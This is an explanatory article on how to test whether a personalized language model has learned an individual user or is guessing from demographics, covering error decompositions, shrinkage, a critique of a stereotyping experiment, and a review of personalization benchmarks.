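# How to Test Whether a Personalized Model Has Learned a Person or Guessed from Demographics

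## What is the difference between knowing a person and guessing from their group?

Personalizing a language model means changing its output based on information about the user. This information may be a user history, which records what that person has said, chosen, written or rated, or a demographic profile, which lists group memberships such as age, sex, education, nationality or party. Either can make the output suit the user better, and a single score for how well it suits them does not usually show which kind of information improved the output.

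Two women, both 34 and living in Canada, ask the same assistant how to start running. Over the past few months, the first has repeatedly interrupted its explanations to ask for just the plan. The second asks for reasons and evidence on injuries, and ignores any plan that comes without them. A model given only their age, sex and country must treat both women the same, apart from random variation in wording. It might offer a gentle eight-week schedule, a paragraph of encouragement and a tip about fitting runs around childcare. Such an answer rests on a demographic guess, which is a prediction about a person based only on their stated or inferred group membership. It is too wordy for the first woman and gives too few reasons for the second, and the childcare tip is irrelevant to either of them if she has no children.

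### How a model comes to use information about its user

The simplest way to personalize a model is to put text about the user into the prompt, and deployed assistants mostly work this way. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people two years after they had first rated chatbots, and tried two such texts. The shorter one used about 175 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to give demographic facts such as age, gender and employment status. The longer one, at about 581 tokens, added a summary that GPT-4o wrote from the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings.

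Long histories do not fit easily into a prompt, so many systems use retrieval. For each request, they search the user's past records and insert only the ones that look relevant. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026), a review of how statisticians handle differences between people, describes this method. Stored memory is similar. The assistant writes notes about a user during one conversation and reloads them in the next.

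Per-user training works on numbers instead of text. In the version that Kirk and colleagues tested, the system places a learned vector for each user, equivalent to ten artificial tokens, in front of the prompt. The vector is a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so only the weights are personal. Someone who took no part in the training gets a generic vector.

The method does not show how the model uses the information. The model may use forty messages about running only to infer that their writer is probably a woman in her thirties, and then apply whatever it associates with that group.

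### Four parts of an answer

Suppose the assistant's makers ask users how much explanation they want, on a scale from 1 to 7. One can write any person's reply as a sum:

*answer = population average + group deviation + individual deviation + noise*

Suppose the average over all users is 4, and 34-year-old women in Canada average half a point higher. The first runner's settled preference is 2 and the second's is 6. A demographic guess would be 4.5 for both, so their individual deviations are −2.5 and +1.5. Either woman's answer might also be a point higher or lower on a given day for no lasting reason, and this variation is called noise.

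*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same sum for judgments of whether a text is offensive: a baseline for the text, a deviation that depends on the reader's demographic profile, and a residual. The residual combines the last two terms of the sum above. Separating them matters here because only the individual deviation is predictable. It persists when the person is asked the same question again, while the effects of a bad mood or a misread question do not.

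Individual signal is the part of a prediction that gets the third term right, and so correctly separates a person from others in the same group. Giving the two runners different answers is not enough. A model that assigned 6 to the first and 2 to the second would look highly personalized but serve both of them worse than the demographic guess. Some models cannot carry individual signal. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which compares how different groups rate chatbots, analyses a participant's preference as a baseline plus effects for age, ethnicity and politics. That is reasonable for a study of groups, but two people who match on all three attributes get the same prediction.

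The group term can be small in practice. In three datasets where many people had labelled the same texts for offensiveness, Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels on a given text. In two of the three, the figure stayed below 3%. Overall agreement was 63–71%, and pairs of people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. These figures cover only judgments of offensiveness and take attributes one at a time. Political views explain more of the variation on political questions, accounting for about 10% of it in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). Roughly nine tenths of the variation in those attitudes is still among people who share a political label, though some of it is noise that no model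 could predict.

The group term looks far more impressive when a test scores averages instead of individual answers. If the leftover parts of people's answers are independent, averaging over *n* people divides their variance by *n* but leaves the systematic part unchanged. When Wang and colleagues gave models the raters' demographics and had them reason about how these might matter, balanced accuracy on individual judgments hardly moved (0.587 to 0.588), but the rank correlation with the whole population's average judgments rose from 0.434 to 0.543. So a model can get better at predicting a population's average while improving very little at predicting any one person in it.

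A model's score can be compared with two baselines. The no-information baseline is the score the model gets when it knows nothing about the user and has to rely on the population average or its own default. The demographic baseline is the score it gets from the demographic profile alone. If a model with a user's history scores above the demographic baseline, the difference may be individual signal. Chen and colleagues build rough equivalents of both baselines without a language model. Using survey data from people outside the test, they take the most common answer among all respondents for the first and the most common answer among respondents with the same demographics for the second.

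The highest benchmark is test-retest agreement, which is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again later. If people repeat themselves on 80 questions out of 100, a model that matches them on 76 has little left to learn. Preferences about assistants seem fairly durable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of a good AI that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. But agreeing with an existing text is easier than producing the same answer afresh. The same researchers also ran a stricter check, which tested consistency within one sitting rather than over time. They compared participants' ratings of four chatbots with their rankings in the same trial, and the two measures gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

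### Which group?

How much of a person's deviation counts as group and how much as individual depends on which attributes define the groups. Grouping by age, sex and country puts the two runners together, but adding occupation and education may separate them. Some of what counted as individual then becomes a group difference, although neither the women nor the model has changed. With enough attributes, every group has only one member, so the individual deviation is zero and guessing from the group is the same as knowing the person.

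Just a few demographic attributes can divide people into very small groups. Eight age bands, two sexes, five ethnic categories and six levels of education make 480 possible profiles. A study with 500 participants then has about one person per profile on average, though in practice many people share the common profiles and some profiles are empty.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how particular people would rate texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but mainly for raters whose combination of attributes nobody else in the test data shared. Raters with common profiles showed no consistent gain, and for people absent from the training data the profile added almost nothing. The model had learned particular people's ratings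 from examples and used their demographics to identify them, so the improvement could be mistaken for evidence that demographics shape ratings.

"It learned the person" is shorthand for a claim that has to include a specific grouping, for example that the model predicts this woman better than her age, sex and country do. A finer grouping makes the test harder, until the groups become too small to draw conclusions about. No grouping is the single true one. Bi and colleagues call a partition of people "a representation, not proof that nature is divided into types."

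Prediction from similar users is hard to classify. Suppose a system finds fifty people, men and women of all ages, who interrupt explanations as the first runner does, and uses them to predict what she will want. Bi and colleagues describe a system of this kind, Persona-DB, which borrows records from matched users when someone has little history of their own. Such a prediction can carry individual signal relative to age, sex and country, because the system needed evidence about her to find the fifty, and the result separates her from the second runner. But the fifty are also a group, defined by behaviour, and the prediction carries no individual signal relative to them because everyone with the same neighbours gets the same prediction.

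In early studies, a person's own data adds only a little to what similar people's data provides. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that sorted news articles into categories using either the user's own history or a similar user's. For people whose data had been part of the training, using their own history improved results by 3.2 percentage points over using the similar user's. For new people the advantage was 0.65 points, too small to be conclusive. *Personal Salience* (2026) studied which passages readers highlight, and found that the advantage of a reader's own profile over another reader's fell from 0.21 to 0.03 as the two readers' topics became more similar. In highlighting at least, most of what looks personal is an interest in certain subjects that other people share.

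### What group information is good for

Using the group can still be sensible. If the assistant has no data on the first runner, 4.5 is a better first guess than 4, provided the half-point difference is real. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi et al., 2024), a survey of the field, also treats grouping users into personas as effective for people with little data.

Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, starts with the group average and shifts the estimate toward the person's own average as their record grows. In the simplest case, the weight on the person's own average is *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of past answers and *k* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of individual deviations within the group. Suppose the two variances are equal, so that *k* is 1, and the first runner's past answers average 2. The estimate for her is 3.25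 after one answer, 2.5 after four, and 2.25 after nine. Noisier answers are weaker evidence, so they would raise *k* and slow the shift.

Stereotyping means applying a group's typical pattern to a person regardless of evidence about that person. In these terms, it is a weight that stays near zero. A model that offers the first runner 4.5 before she has said anything is making a demographic guess, but if it still offers 4.5 after nine clear answers, it is stereotyping. The word implies no hostile intent here. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the same sense for language models, and takes it from the psychologists Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg.

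Fiske and Neuberg (1990), in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, proposed that people's impressions of one another vary in how much they draw on the other person's particular attributes. The continuum runs from category-based impressions, where knowing that someone is an accountant more or less fixes the impression, to individuating ones, where the person's own traits do. In earlier experiments, reported in *Category-based and attribute-based reactions to others*, Fiske, Neuberg and colleagues (1987) paired job titles with traits. When the two were easy to reconcile, participants' liking for the person tended to follow their opinion of the job, and when the combination was hard to categorize, it followed the traits more closely. Similarly, a language model may use a little of a person's history or a lot, so a good test has to measure how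 much.

A large meta-analysis, cited by Rubinstein and Jussim (2025) in *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments*, points against another part of the theory. Highly relevant information about the individual had an average effect of *r* = .71 on people's explicit judgments, compared with .25 for category information, even when participants had no other information. *Re-examining dominance of categories in impression formation* (2018) gives theYet-opposite view as its first premise, that category information generally carries more influence than other information. These effect sizes measure what people rely on and don't directly measure whether they judge correctly. People may combine the two sources quite sensibly in simple situations. *Integrating stereotypes and individuating information based on informativeness under cognitive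 load*, by Vrantsidis and Cunningham, describes perceivers who come close to the Bayesian ideal and rely more on whichever source is more informative.

Whether the group beliefs are accurate is a separate and contested question. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015), in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, argue that human stereotypes are often accurate, and that this is among the most replicable findings in social psychology. Their argument doesn't automatically apply to language models. Chen and colleagues asked four models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer survey questions as people with given demographics. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's gender-role attitudes, but they explained 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. Guesses that rely this heavily on group membership are a poor starting point, even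 for a user with no history.

Accuracy may not be enough to justify a guess, either. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which tests models that process speech, takes the stricter view that adapting to the age or gender in a speaker's voice is appropriate only when the user asks for it. On that view, the childcare tip would be a mistake even if most 34-year-old women in Canada had children.

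## Why can a personalization score reward stereotyping?

A personalization test usually compares a model's predictions about each user with what that user said, then averages the results over many people. This average is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for whether the output suits the person. A rating from an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' outputs, is also a proxy metric. On several common metrics, a model given only each user's group can score as well as one that distinguishes between individual users.

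Suppose four users rate how much explanation they want on a scale from 1 to 7. The two in group A answer 2 and 4, and the two in group B answer 4 and 6. The table compares three sets of predictions: the overall average, each group's average, and each person's real answer plus one point.

| Predictions (A, A, B, B) | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Exact matches | Correlation across all four | Within-group correlation |
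|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 4 | undefined | undefined |
| 3, 3, 5, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0.71 | undefined |
| 3, 5, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

Mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and answer, is 1 in all three cases. The predictions that run one point high separate these four people correctly, and subtracting 1 makes them perfect. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't fix the group averages, because they assign the same number to two people who want different things. Counting exact matches gives the constant 4 the best score, because it is right about two people. Squaring the errors penalizes the constant 4 for its two large misses, but the group averages still tie with the predictions that run high.

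Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the answers, ignoring any constant offset. It is undefined for the model that always predicts 4, because its predictions never vary. Predicting each group's average yields a correlation of 0.71, even though every member of a group gets the same prediction. Within-group correlation removes the credit for differences between groups. When groups are small, one can subtract each group's average prediction from its predictions and its average answer from its answers, then correlate the remainders across everyone. The group-average predictions all become zero, while the predictions that are too high by a constant amount still correlate perfectly with the answers.

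Real models can also rank people partly correctly but get the level wrong. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes this in digital twins, which are models prompted or trained to answer as a specific real person.

### Correlating across questions or across people

In real tests, many people answer many questions, so the answers form a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. An evaluator can correlate predictions with answers along a row (one person's answers to all the questions) or down a column (everyone's answers to one question).

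A predictor can get a high row correlation largely by knowing what people typically say. Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, use an invented man called Tim, who scores 5 for lazy, 7 for self-assured and 7 for friendly on scales from 0 to 9. The average person scores 3, 6 and 8. Someone who had never met Tim and described the average person instead would get a correlation of 0.92 with Tim's scores, mainly because laziness is the lowest of the three in both. That description misses everything particular to Tim, who is two points lazier than average, one point more self-assured and one point less friendly. They call the averages the normative profile and Tim's differences from them his distinctive profile.

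The difference follows from treating each answer as the sum *population average + group deviation + individual deviation + noise*. Along a row, the population average changes from question to question, so a model can raise its correlation by predicting high answers to questions that usually get them. Down a column, the question stays the same, so its population average is constant and doesn't affect the correlation.

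The credit for typical answers can be large enough to hide a model's failure. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared two predictors of 1,567 people's survey answers, GPT-4.1 with a detailed record of each person's earlier responses and the average answer of the other participants. The mean correlation along rows, meaning across each person's answers, was 0.350 for GPT-4.1 and 0.415 for the average answers, even though the averages used no information about the person. The researchers also reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done.

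To fix this, Ahn and colleagues subtract each question's average human answer from both the predictions and the real answers, then calculate the squared correlation over all pairs of people and questions. The resulting score no longer rewards predicting typical answers, but it still rewards predicting group differences. Correlating down a column has the same limitation. In the four-person example, the group averages scored 0.71 on a single question.

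A model that predicts each person's answer as the true average for their group gets a column correlation equal to the square root of the share of variation that the groups explain. If they explain 10%, the correlation is 0.32. Ahn and colleagues cite a large digital-twin study in which the correlation averaged about 0.197 over 164 questions. Demographics alone could in principle produce a correlation of that size. A column correlation counts as individual signal only if it beats a demographic baseline or holds up among people who share a group.

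### Stereotype accuracy and distinctive accuracy

Psychologists met the same problem when they studied how well people understand one another. In a typical experiment, a judge filled in a questionnaire as they thought another person had done, and researchers took close agreement as a sign of empathy. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, the technical report behind his better-known 1955 paper, showed that the score mixed several abilities. He split the squared error into four parts:

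*mean squared error = elevation² + differential elevation² + stereotype accuracy² + differential accuracy²*

All four are errors, even the two with "accuracy" in their names, so smaller is better. Elevation is the gap between the judge's average prediction and the average answer. Differential elevation covers mistakes about which people give higher answers overall, and stereotype accuracy covers mistakes about which questions get higher answers overall. Differential accuracy covers the remaining mistakes, which are about how one person departs from the average on one question, after allowing for that person's general tendency to answer high or low.

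For the four users, this separates two predictors that tied with a squared error of 1. The error is all elevation for the predictions that run one point high, but for the group averages it consists entirely of mistakes about how people differ.

Cronbach tried the method on pilot data from eight applicants for an interviewing job, who had interviewed one another and predicted each other's reactions. Their predictions of which questions would get high answers correlated with the real pattern at about 0.71 on average. Their predictions of how people differed from one another generally had low correlations with the real differences. He warned against generalizing from eight people.

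Cronbach used "stereotype" in an unusual sense. He defined stereotype accuracy as the ability "to predict the norm for Others", meaning everyone the judge assessed, regardless of group. Suppose a judge correctly believes that group B wants more explanation than group A. That belief improves the judge's predictions of how people differ, so it reduces the error in differential elevation or differential accuracy and does not change stereotype accuracy. A judge who knows demographic averages can therefore do well on the parts of the score that seem to measure knowledge of individuals.

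More recent work uses different terms but has the same gap. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, define normative accuracy as how much a judge sees someone as similar to the average person, and distinctive accuracy as how well the judge recognizes the pattern of traits that sets that person apart from the average. People generally show less distinctive accuracy because it is harder to achieve by chance and takes more attention and effort. But distinctive accuracy can include knowledge about a person's group, because some of the ways a person differs from the population average are typical of their group.

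Subtracting the typical profile of the person's own group removes the group's share. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* partly does this in a study of how partners manage their emotions. It calculates average scores separately for men and women and subtracts them before correlating the two partners' profiles. A personalization test can do the same for age, country or any other grouping the tester wants to rule out.

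An overall agreement score can also stay level while a judge learns a good deal about a person. Borkenau and Leising describe research in which people's impressions of others became less normative and more distinctive as they got to know them. An overall score adds the normative and distinctive parts together, so a fall in one could offset a rise in the other.

### Why good predictions vary less than people do

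Giving similar predictions to different people looks like stereotyping, but it can also be sensible caution. Cronbach worked out how much predictions ought to vary. Take one question and set aside any error in the overall average. The mean squared error is then

*s² + t² − 2rst*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the predictions, *t* is the standard deviation of the real answers, and *r* is the correlation between them. For a given *r*, the error is smallest when *s* = *rt*. Unless the correlation is perfect, the best predictions are less spread out than the answers.

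Cronbach's example was a teacher estimating pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of about 16. If the teacher's estimates correlate with the real scores at 0.4, the mean squared error is lowest, at about 215, when the estimates have a standard deviation of 6.4. If the teacher spreads the estimates as widely as the real scores, the error rises to about 307. Guessing the average for every pupil would give 256. So a teacher with some insight can do worse than one with none by placing too much confidence in it. Cronbach also cited evidence from N. L. Gage that judges predicted a stranger better when they described a typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the stranger as an individual.

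Statisticians call moving an estimate toward an average "shrinkage", and partial pooling is a way to choose how far to move it. Shrinkage is legitimate when its size matches how weak the evidence is.

Making predictions vary as much as people do doesn't solve the problem. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained further on people's survey answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread on a typical question, but the share of variation it recovered from people's stable, question-specific differences fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points.

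Conformity to a group-based expectation is equally hard to interpret. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) estimates the average answer to expect from people with given characteristics. Real people's answers correlated with that estimate at 0.436, while answers from Gemini and GPT-5-mini correlated with it at 0.586 and 0.549. The models conformed more than people do, but that alone is not a fault, because an ideal forecast from the same characteristics would have correlated at 1. Their answers are poor substitutes for individuals' answers because their departures from the expected answer did not follow the real person's departures.

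### The "Alignment by Stereotyping" experiment

Zhong and colleagues measured directly whether demographic profiles make models stereotype. They used 1,000 respondents from the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family, religion and trust in government. They drew 55 questions with ordered answers, five from each of 11 subject areas. In early 2026, seven models answered these questions under three conditions.

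In one condition, the model had no information about the user and answered from its "general perspective". In another, it got a profile listing facts such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the dialogue condition, it got a conversation of up to five turns in which a simulated user asked for career or investment advice and mentioned some of the same facts.

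Their main measure of accuracy is a row correlation. For each user, they correlate the model's 55 answers with the person's own 55, and then average over users. The main measure of stereotyping, the homogenization rate, uses distance. They find the group centroid by taking the median answer to each question among people who share an attribute, such as an age band. A user counts as homogenized if

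*distance(model's answers, centroid) < distance(user's real answers, centroid)*

where distance is the square root of the summed squared differences over all questions. The rate is the percentage of users who meet this condition, averaged over six attributes. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues replaced each user's answers with those of another real person from the same group. The substitute was closer to the centroid about 50% of the time, and they treat that figure as the human baseline.

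Three further measures support the main pair. Centroid pull is the average difference between the two distances, and is negative when the model's answers are closer. The variance ratio divides the standard deviation of the model's answers within a group by that of the real answers. Bias amplification divides the distance between groups in the model's answers by their distance in the survey, so a value above 1 means the model exaggerates how much groups differ.

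They also ran a permutation test to check that demographics were involved, shuffling the group labels among users 10,000 times and recalculating the homogenization rate each time. The result counts as significant if the rate with the true labels exceeds 95% of the shuffled rates. The last column below shows how many of the six attributes passed in the profile condition.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment dialogue | Homogenized, profile | Homogenized, dialogue | Attributes passed |
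|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 6 |
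| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 6 |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models, and the same five passed the permutation test on every attribute. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had the higher homogenization rate. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models gain accuracy by replacing individuals with demographic prototypes, that larger models do this more, and that real dialogue partly reverses it.

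### Did the models ignore the person?

The accuracy figures fit the argument about row correlations well. GPT-5.1 scored 0.613 with a profile and 0.584, or 95% of that, with no user information. Part of the 0.584 may not require any knowledge of people's values. The questions have scales of different lengths, including 1–4 and 1–10, and Zhong and colleagues describe no rescaling before they correlate the answers. Without rescaling, choosing the middle of every scale would produce a positive correlation, since the middle is 2.5 on one scale and 5.5 on the other.

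It is harder to show that the model was stereotyping. Stereotyping means disregarding evidence about the individual, and the profile condition supplied none. Two respondents with the same profile produced identical prompts, so the model could do no better than a good demographic guess. Finding that its gains did not come from modelling individuals therefore doesn't show what it would do with a user's history.

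Good guessing should also produce a homogenization rate above 50%. The best guess from group membership alone is roughly the group's centroid, which would homogenize nearly 100% of users. A model that answered like a randomly chosen member of the group would homogenize 50%, but its predictions would be worse. In group A of the four-person example, predicting 3 for both people gives a squared error of 1. Predicting 2 or 4 at random gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2.

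Even a model with plenty of individual signal would exceed 50%. If its predictions of how people depart from the group average correlate with the truth at 0.5, then by Cronbach's rule they should be half as spread out as the real departures. Over 55 questions, the model's predictions would fall closer to the centroid than almost every real person does, and the measure would count nearly all of those predictions as homogenized.

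The permutation test rules out less than its six-out-of-six results suggest. It shows that the models' answers lean toward the user's actual group more than toward random groups, as any competent demographic guess would. The lean may also be modest. Zhong and colleagues report how many standard deviations the true rate lies above the shuffled ones (5.43 on average for GPT-5.1), but not the shuffled rates themselves. If the 1,000 users are independent, a rate near 80% has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate is 31 points above 50%, and by this rough estimate, the true groups account for about 7 of those points. Most of the pull would then be toward answers that are common among people in general.

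Bias amplification is better evidence of a fault, because shrinkage gives no reason to exaggerate the differences between groups. Five models scored above 1, meaning they exaggerated these differences, with QwQ-32B at 1.77 and Qwen2.5-72B at 1.46. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest homogenization rates but scored 0.95, so it described group differences at about their real size. Qwen2.5-7B also looks bad, because its accuracy fell from 0.599 to 0.550 when it was given a profile, while its homogenization rate was 69.4%. Zhong and colleagues use this case to argue that models are not simply optimizing for accuracy. The case does show that the model used the profile badly, although the model had no individual evidence to override.

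GPT-5.1 may have varied its answers too much for the information it was given, even though Zhong and colleagues count its variance ratio as compression. Its answers varied 0.554 times as much as real people's within a group. By Cronbach's rule, that spread would be ideal if the rest of the profile explained about 31% of the variation among group members. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which personal descriptions explained less than 10% of the variation for many tasks. At 10%, the ideal ratio would be 0.32.

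### Does dialogue bring the individual back?

In the dialogue condition, homogenization fell for all seven models, including from 80.8% to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to evidence about the individual that builds up over a conversation. But GPT-5 wrote the simulated users' lines from the same demographic profiles. One profile described a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia, and the simulator had him bluntly demand to know which short course would raise his pay fastest. GPT-5 invented this bluntness, which carried no information about how the real man had answered the survey.

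Moving away from the centroid helps only if the model moves toward the person, and the accuracy scores show little evidence of that. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 0.539 and 0.574 with the two kinds of dialogue, below the 0.584 it scored with no information. Three other models also did worse with either kind of dialogue than with no information. Random variation lowers the homogenization rate just as well as individual signal does. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate in both conditions, and Zhong and colleagues describe its behaviour as consistent with random noise. Qwen2.5-7B is the most favourable case, because its accuracy rose as its homogenization fell when dialogue replaced the profile, but its accuracy was still just below its no-information score.

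An experiment with shortened career dialogues has the same weakness. GPT-5.1 homogenized 85.1% of users after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five. Most of the demographic detail appears in the first turn, so the amount of it does not explain the drop. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because the longer dialogues contained more personal conversation. They give no accuracy figures for the shorter dialogues, and the personal conversation was synthetic at every length.

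The prompts also changed. With a profile, the model was told to act as a chatbot giving personalized responses, while with a dialogue it was told to take the user's perspective, and the question began "Assume you are me". *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares three ways of asking a model about values: giving it facts about its user, having it play a persona, and having it forecast people's answers. The three methods produced markedly different results across model families. Some of the change between profile and dialogue may therefore come from the different instructions.

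Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM, which did contain evidence about real individuals. Three of the four models moved significantly further from the group centroid when given the conversation instead of the profile, and the fourth showed a smaller, inconclusive change. This is the strongest evidence that the drop in homogenization is not an artefact of synthetic users. However, the comparison measures only distance from the group, so it can't show whether the models moved toward these people or in some other direction.

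### Telling shrinkage from stereotyping

A test for stereotyping has to give the model evidence about the individual and check whether its predictions change enough in response. A small experiment by Zhong and colleagues came close to this. When they gave GPT-5.1 the demographic profile plus statements drawn from the person's own survey answers, such as that this user strongly values family, homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the statements gave the model more clues about the user's group. But a model could also end up closer to the centroid than the person was if it used the statements well and remained suitably cautious about the other questions. Accuracy would help separate these explanations, but they don't report it for this condition.

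Within-group correlation measures whether predictions track differences between people in the same group, but not whether they get the size of those differences right. Suppose a model with access to the four users' histories predicts 2.9 and 3.1 for group A, and 4.9 and 5.1 for group B. It puts the members of each group in the right order, so its within-group correlation is 1. But it predicts a difference of 0.2 within each group when the real difference is 2, and its mean absolute error is 0.9, only slightly better than predicting the group average for each user.

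The problem shows up in the slope of a regression line that uses each person's predicted deviation from the group average to predict their real deviation. In Cronbach's notation the slope is *rt*/*s*, which equals 1 exactly when the predictions have their ideal spread. A slope below 1 means that the model exaggerates differences between people, and a slope above 1 means that it understates them. Noise in people's answers makes the slope less certain but does not change it on average. In this example the slope is 10, so the model predicts the right differences at a tenth of their real size.

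## What do the main personalization benchmarks actually test?

Testing whether a model has learned a person or guessed from demographics requires real answers from several people in the same demographic group, and a record of who belongs to which group. Most personalization benchmarks lack at least one of these. Some contain real people's writing or ratings but omit their age, sex and nationality. Others use fictional users, so a researcher or a language model also had to decide what those users want.

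### Benchmarks built from real people's records

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark that researchers still use. It draws on public datasets that show which items came from the same user, so a person's earlier items can serve as a user history. Three of its seven tasks involve classification, such as predicting the 1-to-5-star rating someone gave a product. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) describes another of these as identifying citations that fit a researcher's interests and past citations. In the other four tasks, the model writes something short in the user's style, such as a headline, the title of an academic paper or a reworded tweet.

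In LaMP, the model sees a new item and some of the user's past ones, and is scored on how closely its output matches what the user actually chose or wrote. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes a time-based version in which systems train on people's early records and predict their later ones. A retrieval system in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) beat a non-personalized model, which had no information about the user, by 15.3% on average, with gains between 1.0% and 33.8% across the tasks. LaMP supplies no demographic profiles, so we can't tell how much of the 15.3% would have come from knowing a person's age and sex.

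*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) includes profiles of its 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries. They gave their age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and other details, and described their values in their own words. Each participant then had about six conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see.

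PRISM is a dataset rather than a fixed test, so evaluators choose what a model is given and what it must predict. They can supply a person's profile, earlier conversations or both, and score the model on how well it predicts that person's ratings of new answers. A demographic baseline is possible but not simple to build, because participants wrote their own prompts and people in the same group rarely rated the same answer. Evaluators therefore usually have no group average to look up, as they would for a survey question, and must estimate how the group would have rated an answer from its members' ratings of other answers. People also use the rating slider differently, so one person's 70 may be another's 50. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing only answers that the same person rated side by side.

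In the PRISM survey, participants rated how important they considered qualities such as factuality and creativity. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a favourite answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, a model could score perfectly on a benchmark of stated preferences without producing the answers users rate highest.

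### Benchmarks with invented users

PrefEval uses only preferences of this sort. A simulated user states a preference, or reveals it by choosing between options or in dialogue, and later asks a question to which it applies. The model writes a reply or picks one from a list, and is scored on whether it follows the preference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested ten models on 20 topics and found that accuracy fell below 10% once conversations passed ten turns, unless the prompt included help such as a reminder. When the preference is explicit, the test mostly measures whether the model remembers and applies it, which doesn't require inferring what the user is like.

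*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, which tests models on users whose tastes change over time. GPT-4o wrote histories for 20 personas and turned each into as many as 60 chat sessions. The model being tested reads the sessions, along with the user's name, age, gender, race and occupation, and picks the best of four replies to a new message. The wrong replies use outdated preferences or facts that don't fit the user's current situation. The best models of early 2025 scored about 52%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

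*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) hides the preferences in ordinary requests, such as a request for help polishing an email that happens to mention what the user eats. GPT-5 generated and checked the data for its 1,000 personas, and OpenAI's models scored between 37% and 48%. Accuracy dropped to 17.5% when the model had to distinguish the user's own preferences from someone else's. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) extends the idea to agents that search a user's records across several platforms, and the strongest agent solved slightly more than half of the benchmark.

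*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a full persona, so the model doesn't need to infer anything about the user. It also supplies a question and two answers, and the model has to choose the answer that suits the persona better. The paper expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 invented personas and kept 200 for the test. Nine annotators decided the correct answers by majority vote. GPT-4.1 had the highest overall accuracy, at 80.0%, but scored 69.1% on the hardest questions written for a specific persona, where guessing gives 50%. Models given relevant retrieved memories instead of the persona did no better than models given neither. This may be because the annotators judged the answers against the persona, so only a model that sees the persona has the information they used.

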